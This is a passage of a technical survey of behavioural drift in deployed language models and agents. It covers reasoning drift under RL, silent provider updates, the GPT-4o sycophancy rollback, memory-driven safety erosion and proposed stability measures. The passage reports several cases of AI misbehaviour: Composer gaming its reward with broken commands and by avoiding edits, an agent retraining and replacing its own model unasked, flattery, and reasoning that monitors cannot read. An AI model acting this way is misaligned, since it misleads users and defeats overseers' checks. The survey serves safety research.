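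Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, study a loop that also uses the model's explicit ratings to select among its answers. They assume that progress depends on how much this selection improves the answers. As training closes that gap, progress decays exponentially and the model levels off. The curves match experiments well, but they are fitted to the data, not proved. The quantity that levels off is again the model's uncertainty about its own answers, which tends to track accuracy but is not the same thing.

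In SAIL, the model produces pairs of answers and human annotators choose between them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, show that its training objective is guaranteed to be single-peaked only in a region near the starting parameters. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model and project the parameters back whenever they leave a fixed ball. With a strong enough penalty, training converges to the best point in the ball.

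These additions resemble leakage and projection in adaptive control, and they have a similar drawback. The loop converges to the optimum of the penalized objective, which the penalty pulls towards the reference model. The proof also requires every direction in parameter space to have a noticeable effect on the model's answers, a condition similar to persistent excitation. It covers only models whose parameters enter linearly, as they do when training changes just the last layer. Neural-Fly's proof has the same restriction.

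### Drift in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and nothing grades the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates complete examples, reasoning included. They define language drift as the average over prompts of

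$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi\big) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{human}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{human}}(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $y$ is a text containing reasoning and an answer, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The drift is large when the model rarely writes what people would write.

The theorems concern any series of model versions in which the training measure never gets worse. The drift has no upper bound with verifiable rewards, but it is bounded with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a model can word its reasoning plainly or in a garbled way and gets the answer right in both cases, while people write plainly nine times out of ten. If the model's probability of plain wording falls from 50% to 1%, the drift rises from 0.4 to 3.8, and at one in a million it reaches 12, while the reward stays the same. Supervised fine-tuning on human text rules out any fall below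 the initial 50% in such a series, because that would make the fit to the examples worse.

Sullivan and Koller's argument is a Lyapunov argument, although they do not present it as one. The gap between the model's loss on the examples and the lowest possible loss is zero when the model matches the examples and positive otherwise, and by assumption it never rises. The models with a loss no higher than the initial one therefore form an invariant set, and drift is bounded on that set. The reward does not bound drift in this way because it does not depend on the wording. The result resembles parameter drift in adaptive control, where the gain grew while the tracking error appeared to improve.

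Neither theorem predicts what a real training run will do. In practice, the loss can sometimes rise, and the bound for supervised fine-tuning may be large. Sullivan and Koller also stress that reinforcement learning allows drift but does not necessarily cause it, and they cite evidence that models trained this way tend to stay close to the original.

A third theorem proves that any cap on drift also caps the achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller draw a stronger conclusion from it, suggesting that training at the frontier cannot keep reasoning readable without hurting performance. But their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly their words but answers correctly 99.9999% of the time. Its drift is about 1.1, and the drift goes to infinity as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even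 though its reasoning is still in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people's reasoning on a hard task is mostly wrong, a model that reasons the same way but answers correctly must be using the words in a new sense. This is a fair point for such tasks, but the theorem doesn't show how much readability would be lost for a given gain in reward, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

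To test whether drift occurs, researchers trained each of three small models on school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer would follow. For two of the three models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The third showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. This fits the hypothesis that drift arises when a model has to find new ways of solving problems, though three models and one dataset are weak evidence.

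For the two models that drifted, Sullivan and Koller also compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. Each resulting model's reasoning was harder for the other models to follow than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't count on a model trained on the same data with a different seed to read and monitor the reasoning.

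## Language models and agents whose behaviour changes after release

The theorems on retraining assume that someone keeps track of the model's versions, but people who use a commercial language model often can't tell when its version changes. Behavioural drift, a change over time in how a deployed model responds to the same kind of input, can come from new training, from changes to the provider's instructions and settings, or from notes the model keeps from earlier tasks.

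### Updates under an unchanged name

In August 2025, the benchmark Spiral-Bench tested how GPT-5 responds to users who slide into delusions or conspiracy theories. In October, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, repeated 14 of its conversations through OpenAI's programming interface (API), using the same model name. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions had outweighed helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one, but in October that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

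GPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating how the app behaves.

A provider can alter a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

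### Learning from customers, users and past tasks

Business customers also change models by fine-tuning them, or continuing their training on the business's own examples, for work such as legal research or medical triage. This can affect behaviour unrelated to the examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code led a model to assert that AI should enslave humanity.

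Some companies keep training their models on data from live use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its Composer model using the reactions of the programmers who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The system converts user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests, and deploys the new version if the tests show no significant regressions. For Tab, an earlier model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

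Composer learned two tricks this way. The training system discarded examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Part of its reward also depended on its edits, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, just as nothing in the one-number controller could lower a gain that had drifted up. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

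Continual learning is also becoming a service that developers can add to an existing agent. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), the agent calls an ordinary chat API while the system behind it stores the conversations and trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on them. Fallah and colleagues tested the system on a model that had to obey several complex rules while an attacking model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender's success rate rose from 27% to 75% over 100 scenarios, and it averaged 61% on scenarios it had not yet seen.

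Reusing stored conversations speeds up learning, but only up to a point. With one of the training algorithms, results improved as the system kept each conversation for longer, up to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the old conversations came from a model that had since changed. The MIT rule had a similar weakness, since it corrected out-of-date errors.

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents an external memory of short written rules and had them attempt 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote down what it had learned. When agents were told only whether they had succeeded, their success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When they were also given the correct actions after each failure, it was 2.6 times that of an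 agent without memory, partly because the same tasks were repeated.

The memory also worked across models. The share of tasks Mistral Large solved rose by 22 percentage points when it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. A limit on how much a model's weights may change would not restrict this kind of change in behaviour.

Guarantees for learning systems often assume that only an approved process changes the weights. But in September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent in controlled experiments had retrained and replaced its own model without being asked.

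### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want working code and react badly to a model that games its reward. This check only helps when users dislike the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after users in early tests liked it. The company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

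OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate the model's answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

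Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.8 points more reward than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.3. Tested alone, each change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.5. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and further training makes it increasingly common.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | generally good |
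| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | none existed in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm that malicious users might do. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked its expert testers to look for it. It gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to the testers' unease and released the model. It later called this decision a mistake.

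The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The stored earlier version served as the fixed backup controller, but nobody had set an alarm in advance to trigger the switch.

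OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The tests catch this failure if it happens again. Letting concerns block a release is more useful against the next unfamiliar failure, though it relies on people acting on a vague impression that the data contradict.

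### Agents that become less safe by doing harmless tasks

The GPT-4o update involved new training on a questionable signal. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that agents can become less safe without any new training, just by remembering how they completed harmless tasks.

The researchers tested seven models in two environments. In one, the agents performed ordinary tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums. In the other, the agents planned chores in a simulated household. Each agent stored lessons from its tasks and consulted the three most relevant ones at each later step. They then gave it harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of tests in which it behaved unsafely. The table shows this rate before and after the agents received a fixed memory built from harmless tasks.

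| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Other web safety tests | Dangerous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
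| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Claude's rise from 17 to 23, for example, is a difference of only six out of 100 harmful browser tasks. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Zhao and colleagues also let the memory grow while the agents worked, and repeated the safety tests every 10 or 20 tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. In one longer run of more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They interpret this as a continued decline in safety, but random variation could account for much of a three-point difference on 657 test cases, so the run is better evidence that safety did not recover than that it kept getting worse.

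One possible reason the drift levelled off is that the agent reads only three memory entries at a time, however large the memory grows, which limits their influence. When Zhao and colleagues let agents read more entries, the agents behaved less safely. So the drift may well be bounded, but nobody has proved a bound, and the agents settled at a worse level than they started at.

To rule out longer prompts as the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was 37% without memory, 51% with a growing memory and 38% with the extra text, so the content of the memories must matter. In most cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, it had supplied a useful procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside. The memories described how to complete tasks but rarely covered when to refuse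 them.

In another experiment, the researchers also gave the agents 50 harmful tasks and controlled what they remembered about them. GPT-4o became even less safe when it remembered carrying out these tasks. Remembering refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

### What training on one task does to other behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless material causes drift as well, though not always for the worse. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 other aspects of their behaviour, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept shutdown. Like Sullivan and Koller, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

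Four models and 15 aspects give 60 results for each method. Elcock and colleagues counted a result as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of more than 5 percentage points.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shift | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

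The smaller drift under reinforcement learning is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorems, which allow unlimited drift in a model's wording under such training but don't predict it.

With supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 got worse. These gains and losses would largely cancel out in an average, even though individual results moved by as much as 26 points.

Penalising the model for departing from its original output probabilities reduced the drift. In tests on two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average shift from 4.7 to 2.3 points. Like leakage in a controller, the penalty pulls the model back towards a default, which undoes improvements as well as damage. Stopping training early is unlikely to help much, because a good deal of the drift appears by the time the model has learned its task.

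Some behaviours, including sycophancy, partly recovered later in training, but the models' internal activity kept moving away from that of the original. Even if a test score returns to its old value, the model may still differ internally from the original.

### How small a change a test can detect

Language models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and most researchers grade the answers with another model, which makes mistakes of its own. If a model's measured rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the model itself may not have changed. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish the two rates reliably. He approaches the problem as one of calibration in his drift instrument, much as a laboratory checks a scale before trusting it.

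The instrument is a set of questions about particular tendencies. Thirty of them, each in six wordings, cover self-interest, such as whether the model would take access or resources that its task doesn't require. A separate model classifies the answers, and the score is the percentage classified as aligned. Drift is the difference in this score between two versions of the tested model.

Kaplan first measures noise by comparing each model with itself. Each model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, this difference was typically about 3 points. Most of it came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the classifier, so asking more questions improves the measurement more than using a better classifier does.

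He then creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions. Some training sets contain only correct answers, and in others a chosen share of the answers is subtly harmful. He compares each model with one trained only on correct answers to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. This comparison is needed because, in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

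The instrument has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 2.8 standard errors. For a model trained on 75% harmful answers, the standard error on self-interest was about 1.1 points, so the smallest drift the instrument could detect that reliably was 3.2 points. Halving this limit would take four times as many questions. The measured drift was −1.2 points, too small to count as a change. Kaplan reports how much drift could have gone undetected, rather than reporting none. The reported figure is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, which here was 3 points either way.

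A single overall score would not have revealed the effect of even the strongest dose of harmful answers in training. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a model trained entirely on such answers for seven tendencies. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. An 18-point drop in one of seven equally weighted scores lowers the average by only 2.6 points if the others stay the same. Kaplan had singled out self-interest because it changed so much, and choosing a result that way tends to exaggerate the effect, so he repeated the test with new questions. The score still fell by 12 points, far too much to be noise.

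### Drift that appears when reasoning is off

The 3-point bound held only in the setting where Kaplan tested the model. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, for different shares of harmful training answers.

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
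| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the same weights seemed unchanged with reasoning on but were 30 points worse with it off. Readings of the model's internal activity had also moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. These readings need careful interpretation, because fine-tuning on correct advice moved one of them even further.

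About 256 tokens of reasoning, a few short paragraphs at most, were enough to hide most of the drift at that dose. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the answers were not concealing bad intentions expressed in it. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. He suggests that reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. He has not yet tested either explanation directly.

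This is another reason to take changes around a model seriously. A provider that lowers the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did for Claude Code, might expose drift that earlier tests could not have detected. Claude Code users complained about quality, but there is no sign that the change exposed such drift. Kaplan recommends testing every reasoning model both ways.

He tested only two small models that he had changed deliberately, not any provider's updates. The method also detects only what its questions cover. Without questions about flattery, it would probably have missed the change in the GPT-4o update, as OpenAI's own tests did. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently could also avoid detection. The questions do look like tests, although the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the rest.

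When a model is updated frequently, changes too small to detect can add up. If every update made the model one point worse, a test with a limit of 3 points would usually pass each new version when comparing it with the one before. After 30 updates, the model would be 30 points worse, which would take just over six days at one update every five hours. Testers can catch such a decline by also comparing each version with the original release, if someone has kept it and can still run it under the same settings.

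## Proposed Lyapunov functions for deployed AI models

Comparing each new version with the original release shows how far a model has drifted, but only after it has drifted. A Lyapunov function would offer more, because it comes with a proof that updates cannot raise it. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose such functions for general AI models, or at least borrow the vocabulary. To guarantee anything about behavioural drift, a proposed function $V$ has to pass three tests:

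1. $V$ is zero only if the model behaves acceptably.
2. Someone has proved that $V$ does not rise under the updates the model actually receives.
3. The operator can compute $V$, or an upper bound on it, while the system runs.

When data are noisy or keep changing, a proof that $V$ ends up below a known level would be enough. The third test matters more here than in adaptive control, because nobody has an equation for a language model that could be used to prove in advance that $V$ will decrease.

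### Prediction error

*Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that combine text and images, for example to detect misinformation, when the data change over time. Its Lyapunov function is $V = e^2/2$, where $e$ is the prediction error. A controller adjusts the learning rate and shifts weight towards whichever source is currently more accurate. In one example, the text error is 0.8 and the image error is 0.2, so the weight on text falls by 0.03 per step, from one half to zero in 17 steps.

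In the simplest case the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_t + \delta_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ measures how effective learning is, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of the changing data. This is the learner with a moving target again, so a limit on the changes also limits the final error.

The general theorem extends this to real networks, but its proof has a gap. The proof requires every learning step to remove at least a fixed share of the error, and justifies this by assuming that the network is large enough to represent a good solution. That assumption does not guarantee that the updates move towards such a solution. The proof also multiplies the effect of the changing data by the learning rate, although the equation it starts from does not, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it includes only a thousandth of that effect.

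Computing $e$ requires the correct labels. In the experiment, every batch came with them, and the error fluctuated but stayed contained. A deployed misinformation filter gets labels only after someone has checked the posts. Computing $e$ is even harder for a language model, because most requests have no single correct answer to compare the output against.

### A reliability signal

Rankawat (2026), in *Parent-Guided Adaptive Reliability (PGAR)*, slows learning when it becomes unstable. A reliability score $R$ between 0 and 1 combines signals for sudden jumps in the loss, overconfidence and progress in recovering from earlier trouble. The learning rate is proportional to a power of $R$. If that power is one half, a drop in $R$ from 1 to 0.25 halves the rate. The proposed function is

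$$V = L + \kappa(1-R),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\kappa$ a positive constant.

The proof sketch assumes that $1-R$ shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, apart from limited noise. But $R$ depends on how the learner behaves, so this assumes much of what a stability proof should establish. Even with the assumption, the noise and the step size add positive terms that remain when the gradient is zero, so $V$ can rise near the optimum. At best, the argument shows that $V$ eventually stays within a bound. Slower learning is also not always safer, as the example of the learner with two alternating losses shows.

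An operator can compute this $V$ during training, but a low value means only that the model fits its training signal smoothly and with suitable confidence. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the training signal was at fault, so $V$ could have stayed low while the model grew more flattering.

The method did well as a training aid on small image datasets. On handwritten digits, the loss settled 126 steps after a disturbance, compared with 210 for Adam, a standard optimizer, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 3.2% to 1.7%.

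### An energy that falls on 47% of steps

Mhapsekar, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Utility driven Resource Orchestration for Resilient AI (AURORA-AI)*, divide a computing budget among five simulated models. Their Lyapunov function is an energy computed from the parameters $\theta$,

$$V = \tfrac12\,\theta^\top P\,\theta,$$

where $P$ is a matrix that makes $V$ positive for every nonzero $\theta$. So $V$ is zero only when every parameter is zero, and a neural network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input. They want the system to settle at some useful $\theta^*$, and they require $V$ to fall everywhere except there. That is impossible unless $\theta^*$ is itself zero, because at $\theta = 0$ the energy is already at its minimum.

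In the simulation, $V$ fell on 47.0% of steps, compared with 43.3% when every model got an equal share of the budget. Mhapsekar and colleagues count this as satisfying the Lyapunov condition for more of the run. A run of 350 steps has 349 changes in $V$, so the percentages correspond to 164 and 151 decreases. Chance could easily produce a difference of 13 steps in a single run.

Even if $V$ fell on a much higher percentage of steps, that would not guarantee stability, because the percentage ignores the size of each change. Suppose $V$ falls by 0.1 on 90% of steps and rises by 1 on the other 10%. The average change is $-0.09 + 0.10 = +0.01$ per step, so $V$ grows by about 10 over 1,000 steps. If $V$ instead falls by 1 on 47% of steps and rises by 0.1 on the rest, the average change is about −0.42 per step, which is much better even though $V$ falls less often.

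For systems with random disturbances, a stability proof can allow the Lyapunov function to rise occasionally if its *expected* change is negative whenever the state is far from its target. Mhapsekar and colleagues state a condition of this kind for "a suitable Lyapunov function", but they do not construct one.

Their budget controller may still be useful. After a simulated shock, $V$ returned to its usual level within about 20 steps, compared with about 70 when the budget was shared equally. But they report that performance recovered at once, so $V$ and performance did not move together even in their simulation.

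### Surprise and change

The monitor in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) needs no labels. It tracks an agent that answers questions by searching for documents, and measures how much each retrieved document differs from what the agent's internal state predicts. It squares this difference and averages the squares over the last three steps to get a score. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores recorded in normal operation, so about one normal score in 20 would also trigger an alarm.

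Starting at step 5 in each of 120 test runs, the search tool returned documents for a different question. The monitor detected this in 79% of runs, on average about eight steps later. Only 3% of the detected runs (about three) then recovered. No agent recovered unless it could switch to another way of searching, because reasoning alone cannot make up for a tool that keeps returning the wrong documents.

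An agent can have low surprise without doing its job. Agents without the recovery system adapted to the wrong documents, so their surprise fell while they moved further from the original question. Or's paper states that stability in this sense does not imply correctness. It reports measurements of surprise but does not prove that surprise stays bounded.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, define "AI dynamics stability" for systems with an internal memory. Let $P_t$ be the system's probabilities for its outputs given its inputs at time $t$. The system is stable if

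$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{t+1}\|P_t) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\|P_{t-1})$$

except at moments when its circumstances change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The definition limits how fast behaviour changes, but not how much it changes in total. Suppose a system's output is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean rises by 0.1 at every step. The divergence between neighbouring steps is always 0.005, so the system is stable by this definition, yet after 1,000 steps its mean has moved by 100. Requiring the divergence to shrink to zero would not limit the total change, because steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also add up to an unlimited distance. The definition also counts a system that has settled on harmful behaviour as stable, because its divergence is zero.

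Ullrich and colleagues offer this as a definition for others to build on, and they do not prove that any particular system satisfies it. They also classify ordinary transformers as systems without memory, so the definition would not apply to a plain language model.

### A budget for forgetting

The continual learning method proposed in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) has a firmer theoretical basis. It stores a few examples from each past task and measures how much worse the model now does on them. A running total, called a virtual queue, grows when this forgetting exceeds an allowance and shrinks when it stays below. Each update balances the loss on the current task against growth of the queue, and gives priority to avoiding further forgetting when the queue is long.

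They prove bounds on both the average queue and the performance lost on new tasks, and one setting controls the tradeoff between them. Raising that setting tenfold cuts the bound on lost performance to about a tenth but makes the bound on forgetting about ten times as large. Both bounds also depend on how much the tasks differ from one another, which an operator can't know in advance.

The operator can compute the queue at any time. What it measures depends on the stored examples, and it compares the model with earlier versions from the same training run, not with an approved version. It would register a loss of refusals of dangerous requests if the examples included such refusals, but otherwise it could stay empty while the refusals disappeared.

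### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

An obvious candidate for $V$ is the distance between the current weights and those of an approved model. The operator can compute this distance exactly and use projection to keep it within a limit, whatever the training data contain. However, it is a weak indicator of the model's behaviour.

Take a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,x) + 5\max(0,-x).$$

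A network with two hidden units has weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 3 and 5 in the second. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 in the first layer and 5 and 3 in the second. This moves the weight vector a distance of 4, compared with its original length of 6, but leaves the output unchanged for every $x$.

A small distance between the old and new weights can also mean a large change in output. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and an update changes each weight by 0.001. The distance is 0.1 whichever way the individual weights move, but the unit's output typically changes by about 0.1 if they move up or down at random and by 10 if they all move up. Training tends to produce coordinated changes because it moves the weights in whichever direction affects the output most.

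Researchers still use the geometry of weights to judge stability. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the dominant directions of each weight matrix before and after training, and treats a large overlap as a sign that the model has kept what it learned. Fine-tuning seldom swaps hidden units, so false alarms from such swaps should be rare. Small coordinated weight changes are the greater concern. A limit on weight distance is useful only if someone has certified that every model within the limit behaves acceptably, as SafeAdapt tries to do.

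The alternative is to compare outputs. Let $\pi_0$ be the approved model, $\pi_\theta$ the current one, and $Q$ a chosen distribution of prompts:

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Swapping hidden units leaves this $V$ at zero, while a change that matters on the chosen prompts raises it. But how well $V$ detects harm depends on $Q$. If an update ruins the answers to one prompt in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the affected prompts. If it does contain one, averaging it with the other 999 makes the change look small. Skills can also degrade independently, so *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures loss separately for each one.

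*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a simpler measure. This is the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. It misses changes in an answer's content. *RADE* treats a changed outcome only as a reason for inspection, since the new outcome may be better.

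Comparing sampled outcomes also adds noise. If a model answers a request 90% of the time and declines it otherwise, the outcomes differ in 18% of repeated pairs. Kaplan cites tests in which unchanged versions of OpenAI's models, when asked again, gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also treats measuring this noise as the first step. The $V$ above avoids this noise if the operator can read the model's probabilities.

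Having a good measure doesn't prove that updates will keep it low. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves, combines distances in meaning, wording and structure into one measure, and shows that small changes in the responses cause only small changes in that measure. An update that changes the responses a great deal can still raise the measure to its maximum.

### How an alignment score moves during fine-tuning

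To prove that $V$ does not rise, someone has to know how an update changes behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an approximate equation for this. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, as rated by a chosen judge on chosen prompts. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one-word answers that do not affect each other in training, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the score by

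$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,\big[D - S\,c_+ + (1-S)\,c_-\big].$$

Here $D$ is positive if the training data resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones. The numbers $c_+$ and $c_-$ measure how concentrated each group of answers is, from 1 for a single answer down to 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

Huang and colleagues call the terms with $c_+$ and $c_-$ the rebound force. Each training step makes room for the training text by lowering the probability of the model's current answers, and the most likely answers lose the most. Suppose $S$ is 0.9, the unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten options, and the training data resemble neither group, so that $D = 0$. If the model always refuses in the same words, the bracket is −0.89. If its acceptable answers are spread evenly over ten wordings, the bracket is −0.08, and the score falls about a tenth as fast.

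The natural Lyapunov candidate here is $V = 1 - S$, but the equation shows that harmless data can make it rise. With a single fixed refusal, $D = 0$, and a learning rate of 0.01, a small $V$ grows by about 1% per step, or tenfold in roughly 230 steps. To keep $V$ from rising, $D$ must be at least $S c_+ - (1-S)c_-$.

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on refusals with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training data were ordinary instructions. Models trained to misbehave also reverted quickly when later trained on harmless data.

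In another experiment, the researchers trained models towards some behaviour for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until their scores were close to the starting level. When the original training resumed, the models that had first been trained for longer changed faster. A misaligned model that later training has repaired may therefore become misaligned again within a few steps, even though its score looks normal. So $S$ does not fully describe the model's state, and a proof would have to include whatever else the weights retain.

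The equation ignores effects that grow with the square of the learning rate. It also assumes that the way training on one text affects others stays roughly constant. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so an operator cannot yet check the condition on $D$ before an update. They also leave open whether the equation holds at industrial scale.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives exactly solvable equations for preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The equations describe the margin, which is the logarithm of how many times as likely the preferred answer is as the other. Under DPO, a widely used method, the margin keeps growing at a slowing rate long after the model has learned the preference, much like the drifting gain of the one-number controller.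 If 5% of the labels are wrong, the margin has a limit, but with a typical setting the preferred answer is about 6 trillion times as likely as the other at that limit.

A related method, IPO, has a built-in target:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tau - 2\tau^2 m.$$

The margin converges to $1/(2\tau)$, and $V = \big(m - 1/(2\tau)\big)^2$ falls at the rate $4\tau^2 V$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5, which makes the preferred answer about 150 times as likely as the other. $V$ is a Lyapunov function for the equation, and an operator can compute it from the model's probabilities for the two answers.

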